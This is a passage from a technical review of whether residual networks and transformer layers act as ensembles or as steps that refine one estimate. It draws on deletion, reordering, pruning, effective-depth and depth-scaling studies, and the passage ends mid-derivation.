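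By the variance formula for ensembles, the typical size of the sum of n uncorrelated block outputs grows as √n, so multiplying the sum by 1/√n keeps its size steady. Multiplying by 1/n would shrink the combined contribution of 1,000 blocks to about 3% of a single block's output. If the outputs are fully correlated, the sum grows as n, and 1/n is the right factor.

Marion, Fermanian and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime*, proved a result of this kind for networks before training. When the layers' starting weights are random and independent, as is standard, only a factor of about 1/√n keeps the output from exploding while still letting the network change its input noticeably. When the weights vary smoothly from layer to layer, the critical factor is 1/n. Benning, Nourdin and Peccati (2026), in *Correlated initialization of deep residual networks*, proved that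 there are cases in between, where the right factor depends on how quickly the correlation between layers' weights falls as the layers get further apart. The right scaling thus depends partly on how alike the blocks are, much as the benefit of averaging does. However, these results are about weights at the start of training and don't show whether trained blocks make the same errors.

Standard image networks already scale their blocks by something close to 1/√n. De and Smith (2020) showed in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks* that, before training, the variance of the running sum grows in proportion to the number of blocks. Batch normalisation, the usual normalisation in these networks, divides each block's input by the square root of that variance, so deeper blocks contribute a smaller share. De and Smith then removed the normalisation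 and gave each block a trainable multiplier. Networks with 1,000 layers trained well when the multiplier started at 1/√n or at zero, but networks with 100 layers failed when it started at 1.

Transformers seem to work better with the smaller factor, 1/depth. *Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared scaling by 1/√depth with scaling by 1/depth in language models of up to 1.9 billion parameters, adjusting the learning rates to suit each. Scaling by 1/depth used computation more efficiently, and the best learning rate stayed the same from 2 to 128 layers only with this scaling. The preference for 1/√n on CIFAR-10 therefore does not hold generally.

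### Whether the theorem verifies the ensemble view

Dherin and Munn write that their formula "verifies this ensemble perspective". This claim is most convincing for the first-order term with λ = 1/n, which is an equal-weight average over n one-block networks. But ordinary training does not optimize any of these networks to predict the answer by itself, and we cannot determine from the formula whether their errors differ.

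The higher-order terms fit the description less well. Each contains derivatives of later blocks, so it describes how one block responds to another, and an ordinary ensemble has no such terms. The second-order terms carry an error in block i into every later block.

The expansion can also fail when λ is not small. With a scaling factor, the two-block example outputs 1 + 2λ + λ·max(0, 2λ − 1). At the input of 1, f₂ is flat, so all its derivatives are zero and the expansion gives 1 + 2λ at every order. This result is exact up to λ = 1/2, which happens to be 1/n. At λ = 1 the expansion gives 3 instead of 4, the same wrong answer as adding up the paths, because the derivatives of f₂ at 1 contain no information about its threshold at 2.

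The low-order terms may not be the most important in trained networks either. Yan and colleagues measured the size of the interaction coefficients in ResNet-18. Sets of four to six blocks accounted for more than 70% of the total squared size, and sets of up to three for only about 14%. In ResNet-34, sets of ten had the largest share. Because large coefficients can partly cancel, these percentages don't measure shares of the output. Multiplying every block's output by λ = 0.1 after training moved nearly all of the total squared size to small sets, as expected from the theory, but it also ruined the network's predictions. Even with λ = 0.5, ResNet-18 agreed with its original answers on only 5% of images. Networks trained with a small λ from the start might depend more on small sets.

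The count of 2ⁿ is misleading even where the split into paths is exact, because all the paths reuse the same n functions. Suppose a path's error is the sum of independent, equally variable errors from the blocks it crosses. A typical path crosses half the blocks, and two random paths share a quarter of the blocks, so their errors have a correlation of about 0.5. By the formula for the effective number of members, all the paths together are equivalent to about two independent members, whether there are 10 blocks or 54. Littwin and Wolf also used the language of ensembles, but acknowledged that theirs was not a real ensemble "due to obvious dependencies".

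### Jets and boosting

Chen and colleagues extended the exact formula for linear blocks to nonlinear ones by using jets, which generalise the approximation by derivatives used above. They split a block's response to a sum into a weighted response to each part, plus a remainder. This turns a two-block network into four paths and a remainder, which in general does not vanish however many derivatives one includes. The same network also has many expansions, depending on the parts and weights chosen. They therefore present jets as a way to rewrite a network for study. In the language model OLMo-7B, for example, they isolated a path through one MLP layer that favours adding "-ing" to the current word. Such a path can help explain what a layer does even if it is not a member of an ensemble.

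A residual network can also be compared to a boosted ensemble, which is built in sequence, with each new member concentrating on the examples that earlier members got wrong. Huang, Ash and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Deep ResNet Blocks Sequentially using Boosting Theory*, attach a temporary classifier after every block and treat the change in score from one classifier to the next as an ensemble member. If the scores for "wolf" after three blocks are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the members contribute 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which add up to 0.9. These differences add up to the last score whatever the blocks do, so the sum alone is not evidence that a network behaves like an ensemble.

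The more substantial result is that error on the training data falls exponentially with depth if each block improves on the previous one by at least a small margin. Huang and colleagues proved this for a method that trains the blocks one at a time, but ordinary training does not require every block to improve the prediction. They also stress that the resulting model is "not a naive (weighted) ensemble". Boosting trains each block to correct the mistakes left by earlier ones instead of averaging independent mistakes, so deleting an early block would change the input to every later one.

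## What deleting, reordering and widening layers shows

Later blocks depend on earlier ones, so deleting a block could ruin a network's predictions. Veit and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with their 110-layer residual network and a plain 15-layer network of a design called VGG. Deleting any one layer from the plain network raised its error to about 90%, no better than guessing among the ten categories. In the residual network, deletion had a visible effect only at the downsampling blocks, which reduce the resolution of the image, and even there the damage was modest.

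Larger changes raised the error gradually. Deleting ten random blocks out of 54 raised it from about 6% to around 20%, and deleting 20 severely reduced performance. Veit and colleagues also swapped random pairs of blocks, leaving the downsampling blocks in place, and the error rose smoothly as the order became more scrambled. They concluded from this smoothness that the network's paths behave like an ensemble.

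### What a gradual decline proves

The loss of paths does not explain this decline. Each deletion halves the number of paths, so ten deletions leave 1/1024 of them, or about 18 trillion. (The paper's factor of roughly 10⁻⁶ is an arithmetic slip.) By the variance formula, cutting an ensemble from 18 quadrillion equally good members to 18 trillion would make no measurable difference, but the network's error more than tripled.

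Veit and colleagues point out that deleting blocks mostly removes long paths, whereas paths of 5 to 17 blocks carry most of the gradient. But deleting ten of the 54 blocks also removes most of these shorter paths. The fraction of paths crossing x blocks that survives is C(44, x)/C(54, x), which is 34% for paths of 5 blocks, 8% for 11 and 1.5% for 17.

A network's accuracy can also decline gradually as blocks are removed, even if the network doesn't average anything. Suppose the right answer is 10 and a network of 20 residual blocks starts from an estimate of 0. Each block adds f(x) = 0.2(10 − x) to the current estimate x, which moves it a fifth of the way towards 10. The full network outputs 9.88. Without one of its blocks it outputs 9.86, and without ten of them 8.93. Swapping blocks doesn't change the output. This network would do well on all of the 2016 tests, but its blocks are identical,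 so they have no diversity and no independent errors to cancel. If training had given them a wrong target of 12, they would all move the estimate towards 12.

Error rises smoothly as blocks are deleted partly because it is averaged over thousands of images. The average can rise gradually even if the network's answer on each image switches from right to wrong at a single deletion. The deletion tests therefore show that few individual blocks are indispensable, but not that the blocks make different mistakes.

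### Replacing depth with parallel branches

Abdi and Nahavandi (2016), in *Multi-Residual Networks*, tested the ensemble view by adding branches to each block. Their blocks compute

y = x + f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_k(x),

so all k branches in a block receive the same input and none can use another's output. On CIFAR-10, a 14-layer network with ten branches per block had an error of 6.42%. Two 110-layer residual networks with the same number of weights, 1.7 million, had errors of 6.61% and 6.37%; they differed in the order of operations inside a block. Six blocks in sequence had almost matched 54.

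This result shows that the task needs far fewer than 54 successive steps. Abdi and Nahavandi took it as support for the view that residual networks behave like ensembles. However, apart from details of normalisation, ten two-layer branches side by side are equivalent to one block with a hidden layer ten times as wide. The result is equally good evidence that width can replace depth, and a wide layer need not contain separate models that could each make predictions on their own.

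Some depth was still necessary. An 8-layer network with 23 branches per block had an error of 7.37%, again with 1.7 million weights. Among smaller networks, an 8-layer network with four branches per block had an error of 9.28%, compared with 7.75% for an ordinary 24-layer residual network with about the same number of weights. This fits the finding that paths 10 to 34 layers deep carry most of the gradient, since an 8-layer network has no paths that long.

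### Blocks as steps of refinement

The main rival to the ensemble account is that the blocks successively improve a single estimate, as in the example with the target of 10. In *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) proposed that a block can work in many different subnetworks because the kind of input it receives hardly changes between them. Within a stage (a group of blocks between two changes of resolution), the first block makes a rough estimate of a set of features and the later blocks refine it. If one block is missing, the next receives a slightly rougher version of its usual input.

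In their formal version, the value of a feature after each block equals its final value plus an error that averages zero over all inputs. They checked this on 5,000 images with a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. The error averaged close to zero in the first three of four stages, and its spread shrank from block to block within each stage. The shrinking spread is weak evidence by itself, because the running total of almost any series of small steps gets closer to its final value as fewer steps remain.

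Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, described what a refining step should look like. Let h be the state that enters a block and g the gradient of the loss (the error that training minimises) with respect to h. If the block's output f(h) is small, then

loss after the block ≈ loss before the block + f(h)·g.

The loss falls when a block's output f(h) points against the gradient g, so training should favour blocks whose outputs do this. In four network designs trained on CIFAR-10, the blocks' outputs did point against the gradient on average, and later blocks' outputs usually did so more strongly. But we would expect this of almost any useful contribution. The members of a boosted ensemble also reduce the loss that remains after earlier members, a resemblance that Jastrzębski and colleagues acknowledge.

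Their experiments with repeated blocks are more informative. They applied the last block of a trained 110-layer network 20 extra times, scaling down its output to keep the activations from exploding. Accuracy rose from 43% to 53% on borderline test images, where a change of less than 10% in probability would change whether the answer was right. Repeating a refining step might well help in this way, but counting one ensemble member's vote 21 times normally would not. There were only 51 borderline images on average, however, so the gain amounts to about five images.

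In another experiment, they trained a 110-layer network that reused one set of weights for every block after the first few in each stage. Its error was 6.62% with separate normalisation for each use, but sharing weights worked badly without it. An ordinary 38-layer network with about as many weights had an error of 6.99%, and the ordinary 110-layer network, with three times as many, had 6.13%. A common function can therefore do much, but not all, of what the separate blocks in a stage do.

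### Where the two accounts differ

The following table compares the results we would expect if blocks were members of an ordinary ensemble, which never use each other's outputs, with those we would expect if blocks refined one estimate.

| Change to the network | Ensemble members | Steps of refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one middle block | Little harm | Little harm |
| Delete more and more blocks | Gradual harm | Gradual harm |
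| Delete the first block | No worse than deleting another | Severe harm |
| Reorder the blocks | No effect | Harm if early steps are coarse and late ones fine |
| Give all blocks the same input | No effect | Harm, since no block can build on another |
| Replace blocks with copies of one | Accuracy falls towards that of one member | Little harm if the steps are alike |

The image networks are not strict ensembles, because reordering their blocks increased the error. The damage from deleting downsampling blocks also fits the refinement account, in which each stage begins with a new rough estimate. Jastrzębski and colleagues found that deleting first blocks was catastrophic in two of their four networks but not in the other two, which included the 110-layer one. Those two had extra layers on the skip route that could change the representation, so their first blocks did not have to.

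### Deleting and reordering layers in language models

Transformers suit these tests because their layers all have the same shape, so a layer can run at any depth. In this research, a "layer" usually means an attention sublayer and its MLP, which are two residual blocks.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeated the single-deletion test on a transformer and found that only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in eight models with 12 to 48 layers. Changes away from the ends of the network left the models with 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy. Deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic in all eight models.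 Swapping the last two layers was catastrophic in the Pythia models but not in the GPT-2 models.

Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. Lad and colleagues took this as evidence that some of the layers' operations can run in either order. They also proposed that, from about halfway through the network, the model predicts the next token by combining the outputs of many components, a stage they call "prediction ensembling". The refinement account also predicts the robustness they cite as evidence for this stage. The model's sensitivity to losing its first layer fits refinement better, but they regard that layer as an extension of the embedding. If so, deleting it reveals little about the later layers.

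Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, ran most of the tests in the table on Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer model, without retraining it. They altered a growing number of middle layers and compared the typical score over several benchmarks. From least to most harmful, the changes were running the layers in random order, reversing them, running them in parallel on the same input and averaging the results, skipping them, and replacing them all with copies of the centre layer. The last was by far the worst and soon reduced the model to guessing.

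The parallel version is the closest to a real ensemble, and it did better than skipping the layers, so the layers can evidently contribute something useful without each other's outputs. But the same layers did better in reverse order, where each could still use what the others had added. Feeding the averaged output through the parallel layers twice more also improved the results. Unlike the members of an ensemble, the layers therefore gain from building on each other's outputs.

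The failure of the copies counts against a simple version of refinement in which every middle layer takes the same kind of step. It does not fit an ordinary ensemble either, because a vote among copies should be no worse than a single member, yet performance dropped to chance. Part of the damage may occur because identical writes add up to a much longer vector than varied ones. In the image network, Jastrzębski and colleagues had to scale down a repeated block to keep activations from exploding.

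Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, compared overwriting one layer with a copy of another to swapping the two layers' positions. Across the models tested, swapping changed the output no more than overwriting did. In two Pythia models, the gap between the two effects grew during training, which suggests that the layers became less replaceable relative to their sensitivity to order. This would happen if the layers acted as ensemble members with different strengths, but also if they made successive edits to different parts of one estimate.

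### What pruning damages

Pruning means permanently deleting parts of a trained model to save computation. It is a harder test than deleting a single layer, because developers want to remove a quarter of the layers or more and still have a useful model. In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) ranked layers by Block Influence, which is one minus the average cosine similarity between the residual stream before and after a layer. A layer that barely changes the stream's direction scores close to zero. They removed the lowest-scoring layers, 27% of Llama 2 7B, without retraining the model.

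The smaller model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, fell only from 45.4% to 44.0%, but its score for summarising news articles fell from 19.4 to 0.7. The 13-billion-parameter version lost about a quarter of its layers, and its summarising score fell less, from 23.5 to 17.6. A developer who tested the smaller model only on multiple-choice questions would have missed that it had almost completely lost its ability to write a summary.

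Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed the block of consecutive layers whose input and output were most similar, then retrained the model briefly. Accuracy on MMLU stayed almost flat until 45–55% of the layers were gone in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B and about 20% in Qwen models, then fell abruptly to chance. The models' text-prediction loss rose slowly and steadily through the point where MMLU accuracy collapsed. The decline was therefore smooth, as Veit and colleagues expected of an ensemble, when measured by loss but not by MMLU accuracy.

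Gromov and colleagues think pruning works because neighbouring states in the deeper part of the network are nearly the same, so a later layer still receives almost its usual input. Theirs is the small-contribution explanation, which does not require layers to vote. They do not attribute the robustness to independent layers, since each layer feeds the next.

Altering a model's layers lowers its scores most on reasoning tests. Any amount of pruning lowered the largest Llama 2 model's scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Sun and colleagues found the steepest declines on GSM8K and on ARC, a set of science exam questions. Running the middle layers in parallel gradually lowered scores on every benchmark except GSM8K, where they collapsed.

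Small errors may accumulate in long answers. If a solution takes 50 steps and pruning raises the chance of a mistake at each step from 0.1% to 2%, the chance of finishing without a mistake drops from 95% to 36%. Gromov and colleagues tested a related idea by having the pruned model write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions. Its accuracy again stayed fairly flat at first, which suggests that length alone is not the cause. But the intact model scored only about 43% in this format, compared with 69% when it answered directly, so the written reasoning was not helping much even before pruning.

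In more recent work, retraining often failed to repair the damage. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) reports that removing even very few layers can destroy a model's ability to benefit from longer reasoning, while its performance on knowledge tests stays stable. The pruned models fell into loops and reflected less on their own answers, and a small amount of fine-tuning did little to help. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) found that pruned models still had deficits in reasoning and arithmetic after nearly 100 billion tokens of further training.

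Given these results, it is also misleading to call a layer redundant without naming a task. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) argues that redundancy depends on the data and the objective used to choose the layers, as well as on the model. Garcia found that the choice of test can matter too. For Qwen3-8B, choosing layers by how well one can replace another did several times as much damage as choosing them by how well they can be swapped. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two methods did equally well.

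### Measuring effective depth

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, summarise the similarity of a model's states in one number. They compare the residual stream after different layers using centred kernel alignment, a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1 and is unaffected by rotations. If L is the number of layers and ρ(k) the average similarity of states that are k layers apart, then

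effective depth = L / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/L)·ρ(k)),

where the sum runs from k = 1 to L − 1. If every pair of states has the same similarity r, this reduces to L/(1 + (L − 1)r), which is the formula for the effective number of members of an ensemble.

In models with at least 7 billion parameters and 32 to 64 layers, the effective depth was between 1.15 and 2.30. A running sum produces low values whatever its layers do, so these figures don't show that the models use only two layers. If every layer's write were the same size and unrelated to the others, the states after layers 16 and 32 would still share the first 16 writes, so their similarity would be 0.5. Over all pairs of states in a model with L layers, the effective depth would be 2L/(L + 1), which is always below 2.

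Gahtan and colleagues found that 15 of the 16 models they tested fell 20–44% below this reference, and they traced the difference mainly to correlations between the layers' writes. But random weights gave values in the same low range. Llama-3.1-8B had an effective depth of about 1.5 after training and 1.1 with random weights, so most of the apparent redundancy comes from the architecture. Effective depth also measures how similar the states are rather than how similar the layers' errors are, so we cannot use it to count independent voters.

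### How much later layers depend on earlier ones

Skipping a layer and measuring how much the later layers' writes change is a more direct test of dependence. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) did this for Llama 3.1 70B on ten mathematics problems. Later writes changed considerably when the skipped layer was in the first half of the network, but little when it was in the second half. The second-half layers also had almost no effect on the processing of later tokens, yet they were about as important as the earlier layers for predicting the current token.

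The second half of this model is more like an ensemble than the image networks are, because its layers make useful contributions that depend only weakly on one another. They still share the input prepared by the first half, including any mistakes in it. Csordás and colleagues describe the second half as making small adjustments to the predicted probabilities, which also fits refinement.

They found no sign that models use more of their depth on harder problems. About the same layers mattered for easy and difficult mathematics problems, and for questions that required more or fewer facts in sequence. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) likewise found no change with difficulty. It also found that the share of layers in effective use stayed roughly constant as models grew, and was no higher in models trained to produce long chains of reasoning.

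This is hard to reconcile with the damage pruning does to reasoning, and the evidence is mixed. Small transformers that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on mathematics used more depth for later steps of a calculation. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) studied GPT-2 and Pythia models fine-tuned on a relational reasoning task. Models that kept their general language ability during training did not reach plausible answers earlier on easier problems, but they varied in how many of their early layers they used to combine information. How a model uses its depth may therefore depend on its training as well as its architecture.

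Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps to predict the states of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one with fewer layers. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, as if the larger model had spread the same computation over more steps. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) proposes that such extra steps help because similar layers average out each other's errors, as in an ensemble.

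## Whether the errors of different layers cancel

If the layers of a network made independent errors, doubling their number would halve the part of the loss that those errors cause. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree on whether this happens in language models. One found that loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to depth, as expected from averaging. The other found that layers come to depend on each other more during training, which the members of an ordinary ensemble do not.

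### Three ways to use depth

In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues distinguish three ways a network might use its layers. In compositional assembly, each layer builds on the last to reach a higher abstraction, for example moving from grammar to meaning to reasoning. Simple inputs should then need fewer layers, so their residual stream should stop changing early. In procedural assembly, the layers take small steps along a smooth curve, much as a computer simulates a planet's orbit one moment at a time. Extra layers make the steps shorter and the result more accurate. In ensemble averaging, each layer makes its own noisy attempt at the same overall change, and the noise partly cancels in the sum.

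To find out which description fits, the team ran about two million tokens of web text through the Pythia models, which are open language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They measured the angle between the residual stream before and after each layer. In the 24-layer Pythia-410M, the first and last layers rotated the stream by almost 90 degrees, while the middle layers each rotated it by about 26 degrees. This even pattern held for 99.6% of tokens. The other 0.4% stopped changing early, and the ones the team checked were the first tokens of documents. In deeper Pythia models, each middle layer rotated the stream by a smaller angle, roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers.

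The even pattern counts against compositional assembly, though an angle measures only how far a layer moves the residual stream, not what the layer computes. Other evidence is less clear. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* compared pretrained models of up to 14 billion parameters and found that some of the larger ones needed fewer layers for easier problems.

Liu and colleagues then measured the angle between the writes of neighbouring layers. In procedural assembly, layers take successive steps along a smooth curve, so their writes should point in nearly the same direction. In the language models the angles were large, so the writes were only weakly correlated. This favours ensemble averaging over procedural assembly.

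When many weakly correlated writes are added together, the part they share can still make up most of the sum. Suppose 24 writes have the same length and every pair has a correlation of 0.1 (an angle of 84 degrees). By the variance formula for ensembles, the shared part makes up about 73% of the squared length of their sum. Some of it may be the right answer and some may be a common mistake, and we can't distinguish the two from the angles alone.

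### Why independent errors give a loss proportional to 1/depth

Suppose a network has n layers and the correct overall change to the stream is t. Each layer attempts the whole change, makes an error eᵢ, and contributes 1/n of its attempt. Together the layers add

((t + e₁) + (t + e₂) + … + (t + eₙ)) / n = t + (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n.

If the errors are independent and have mean squared size s, their average has mean squared size s/n. The loss is lowest when the stream is exactly right, and near that point it rises with the square of the error. The extra loss is therefore about k·s/n, where k measures how steeply the loss rises.

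The loss scales differently when the steps follow a smooth curve. A step of length 1/n misses the curve by about 1/n², because the step is straight and the curve bends. If the n errors are independent, they add up to about √n · 1/n², and squaring this gives a loss proportional to 1/n³.

| Source of the error | Errors independent | Errors all in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy attempts at the whole change | loss falls as 1/n | no improvement with depth |
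| Steps along a smooth curve | loss falls as 1/n³ | loss falls as 1/n² |

The exponent of depth can therefore help to distinguish averaging from smooth steps.

### The fit to the Chinchilla models

Estimating the exponent requires many models that differ in depth, width and training data. Liu and colleagues used the Chinchilla experiments, in which DeepMind trained language models of many sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted 203 losses, which other researchers had reconstructed, to the formula

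loss = A/widthᵃ + B/depthᵇ + C/dataᶜ + E.

The depth exponent b was 1.2 ± 0.3, and the formula differed from the data by 0.4% on average. Excluding the first and last layers from the depth, because they behave differently from the rest, gave an exponent of 1.1 ± 0.2. An exponent of 3 is far outside this range, and 2 is unlikely.

The estimate is less certain than the small mismatch suggests. The team excluded the 40 points with the highest losses, most of them from early in training. When they refitted the formula to random resamples of the 203 points, the exponent averaged 1.01 with a standard deviation of only 0.02. Such a narrow spread is hard to reconcile with the exponent of 1.2 that they got from all the points, so the wider range is safer to use.

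*Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026), by two of the same researchers, repeats the fit with 235 of the points and obtains a depth exponent of 0.97 ± 0.20. This agrees with the earlier estimate but is not independent confirmation, since most of the data are the same. Liu and Gore regard the evidence from Pythia as weaker because its models span a limited range of sizes. In a third family, Farseer, width is always proportional to depth, so their effects cannot be separated.

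Even if the exponent is exactly 1, it may have another cause. Most theories of scaling attribute such laws to the data. In these theories, models learn common patterns before rare ones, and the exponent depends on how quickly patterns become rarer. Liu and Gore argue instead that the exponents come from the architecture and the way models learn, and that they are much the same for a wide range of data.

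### Students that copy a known teacher

To see what each regime looks like when the answer is known, Liu and colleagues trained small residual student networks of 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer teacher network with random weights. Some teachers had the same weights in every layer, so their streams followed a smooth curve, while others had independent weights in every layer, so their streams moved more like a random walk.

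Students of teachers with independent layers had a depth exponent close to 1 in every setting. Their internals also resembled those of the language models, with even angles across depth and nearly perpendicular writes. For students of teachers with identical layers, the exponent rose from 1 to 3 as the researchers made the teacher's output probabilities less concentrated on a few answers. Giving each student block a more accurate method of following a curve raised the exponent to about 4 for identical teacher layers but left it at about 1 for independent ones, as one would expect if only the students of identical-layer teachers were following a curve.

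The exponents near 1 for identical teacher layers came instead from incomplete training. Concentrated output probabilities slow learning, and the exponent kept rising with more training. Language models also learn concentrated probabilities, because the next word is often nearly certain. A language model that takes smooth steps but has not finished training could therefore also show an exponent of 1. Liu and colleagues set this possibility aside because they were studying the loss that remains after training converges. The weak correlation between neighbouring writes is some evidence against smooth steps, but it is not strong, because the writes of students that followed a smooth curve were also far from parallel.

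### What the constant term can hide

The derivation assumed independent errors. If the errors of any two layers have correlation r, the variance formula gives

extra loss = k·r·s + k·(1 − r)·s/n.

The first term, the shared error, does not depend on depth, so a fit can't separate it from the constant E, which researchers usually interpret as the unpredictability of text itself. A loss that falls as 1/depth is evidence that some error averages out, but the layers could still share a large error.

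The fitted numbers leave plenty of room for one. With the exponents fixed at their theoretical values, Liu and Gore obtained a depth term of 2.98/depth and a constant of 1.785, both in nats, the natural-logarithm unit of loss. For a 40-layer model the depth term is only about 0.07. If the formula above is right, the shared error inside the constant is 2.98·r/(1 − r):

| Error correlation r | Shared loss hidden in the constant (nats) |
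|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 1.28 |

At a correlation of 0.1, the shared error would add more than four times as much to a 40-layer model's loss as the error that averages out, and the fitted law would look exactly the same. The larger values are rough, because the loss rises with the square of the error only when the error is small.

An accurate figure for the unpredictability of text would narrow this down, but estimates vary. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, allowed for 0.26 to 0.33 nats per byte on recent web text. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) makes the related point that fits of loss to width and depth, including its own, do not separately measure the error that comes from a model's processing.

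A theorem about trained networks has the same limitation. Gibson and Reisinger (2026), in *Outputs Converge Faster than Hidden States in Trained Deep ResNets*, compared a residual network with the infinitely deep and wide network that it approaches as it grows. For L blocks with M neurons each and a running sum of D numbers, they proved that, with high probability, the two networks' outputs differ by at most about

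1/L + 1/√(LM) + D/(LM),

up to constant factors, after a fixed number of training steps. The middle term comes from averaging over all LM neurons, whose starting weights are random and independent. Some averaging therefore survives training, but it is averaging over neurons, so widening the blocks helps as much as adding more of them. If D and M grow as L², which Gibson and Reisinger consider close to the shapes of large models in use, this term also shrinks faster than the other two.

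The theorem is about how far a finite network's output is from the infinite network's output, which may itself be wrong. If the infinite network classifies a husky as a wolf, larger finite networks will approach the same wrong output.

### Shared error in small attention models

In a sufficiently simple model, researchers can measure the shared error directly. Three of the researchers behind the depth law took part in such a study: Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, trained small attention-only networks to find the two items in a list most similar to a query and average their labels. Every layer read the same unchanged list, so the layers could equally well have run side by side. The network was an ensemble by construction, and its loss split exactly into

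loss = C + (A − C)/L,

where L is the number of layers, A is the average squared error of a single layer, and C is the average product of two different layers' errors. C corresponds to r·s in the variance formula.

As the networks got deeper, C and A − C settled at constant values, and the loss fell as 1/L towards a floor set by C. The floor arose because the correct solution puts exactly half of the attention on each of two items and none on the others, but softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights, always gives the other items some weight. Every layer therefore made a similar mistake, and adding layers did not remove it.

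Peng and colleagues stress that the split does not by itself imply a 1/depth law, because C and A − C could change with depth. The law also depended on the design. Networks with linear attention, which has no softmax, had exponents between 1.1 and 3.3 on an easier task, depending on the data. When the researchers let the list change from layer to layer, as the context does in a real transformer, the loss still fell roughly as 1/depth for two items, but with 16 items it quickly stopped improving with depth.

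### Computation that layers produce only together

The second study measured dependence between layers instead of loss. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, defined the connected component in the same way as Yan and colleagues' interaction coefficients: it is the part of a set of layers' joint output that no smaller subset produces. Let F₁₂ be the result of running layers 1 and 2 in order, F₁ and F₂ the results of running only one of them, and F₀ the unchanged input. For two layers, the connected component is

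F₁₂ − F₁ − F₂ + F₀.

In the two-block example used earlier, this is 4 − 3 − 1 + 1 = 1. If neither block used the other's output, the result would be zero.

For three layers, we subtract the results for all pairs, add back the single layers, and subtract the input:

F₁₂₃ − F₁₂ − F₁₃ − F₂₃ + F₁ + F₂ + F₃ − F₀.

For example, suppose a third block computes max(0, x − 3.5). It adds 0.5 when it receives 4, but nothing when it receives 3 or 1, so it contributes only if both earlier blocks are present. The formula gives 4.5 − 4 − 3 − 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 0.5.

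Kim and Lim applied this measure to language models at successive stages of training, using published intermediate versions of five Pythia models, OLMo-1B and Amber-7B. They measured sets of two to six neighbouring layers and divided the size of each connected component by the size of the last layer's actual write. A value of 1 means that the two are equally large, not that the component is the whole write. Values can exceed 1.

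The connected components grew in all 35 combinations of model and set size:

| Layers in the set | Start of training | End of training | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30–0.43 | 0.52–0.80 | 1.6–2.1 |
| 3 | 0.11–0.21 | 0.36–0.74 | 3.0–4.8 |
| 6 | 0.02–0.07 | 0.37–1.40 | 14–64 |

For OLMo and Amber, "start" means the earliest published version, which was already partly trained. In Pythia-1.4B, the values stayed near their starting level until the model had trained on about 2.1 billion tokens, then rose.

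The large growth factors for bigger sets may mostly reflect one moderate change compounded across layers. If training makes each layer's write affect the next layer's about 2.2 times as strongly, the growth factors for sets of two to six layers should be roughly 2.2, 4.8, 11, 23 and 52. The measured factors for Pythia-410M were 1.8, 3.9, 9.1, 21 and 47. Part of the change could also come from the size of the earlier writes, which Kim and Lim did not adjust for. A layer that makes larger writes will alter later layers more, even if they process their input as before.

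### Deleting the connected component

A connected component could be large and still have little effect on the model's predictions. Kim and Lim tested its effect by subtracting the component from the residual stream just after the last layer of the set and running the rest of the model as usual. For comparison, they subtracted a random vector of the same length at the same place. The table shows the factor by which perplexity increased.

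| Model | Layers in the set | Connected component | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 2 | 6.6 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 809 | 2.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6 | 1,253 | 898 |
| Amber-7B | 3 | 1.8 | 1.05 |
| Amber-7B | 4 | 1.1 | 1.04 |

Removing the connected component did more harm in all 35 combinations, so later layers rely on it, but the size of the effect differed greatly between two models with about the same number of parameters. A random vector is also a weak baseline, because the residual stream of Pythia-6.9B has 4,096 dimensions and most random directions in it have little effect on later layers.

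The 809-fold increase in Pythia-6.9B's perplexity, from 19.3 to about 15,600, probably overstates how much the model depends on these components. Removing three whole layers raised perplexity less in every case Kim and Lim report for this model, to between 35 and 4,859. Subtracting the connected component may leave the stream in a state that later layers never receive in normal use. The measurement itself has a similar weakness because it runs layers on inputs that lack the contributions of earlier layers.

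### Averaging within groups, dependence between them

A 1/depth law and strong dependence between layers can both occur in the same network. Suppose that half of a network's n layers retrieve what the model knows about a landmark, and the other half use this to name the city. Each half averages n/2 independent errors of mean squared size s, so its own error has mean squared size 2s/n. If the city-naming half multiplies any error it receives by g, the final error has mean squared size

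(1 + g²) · 2s/n.

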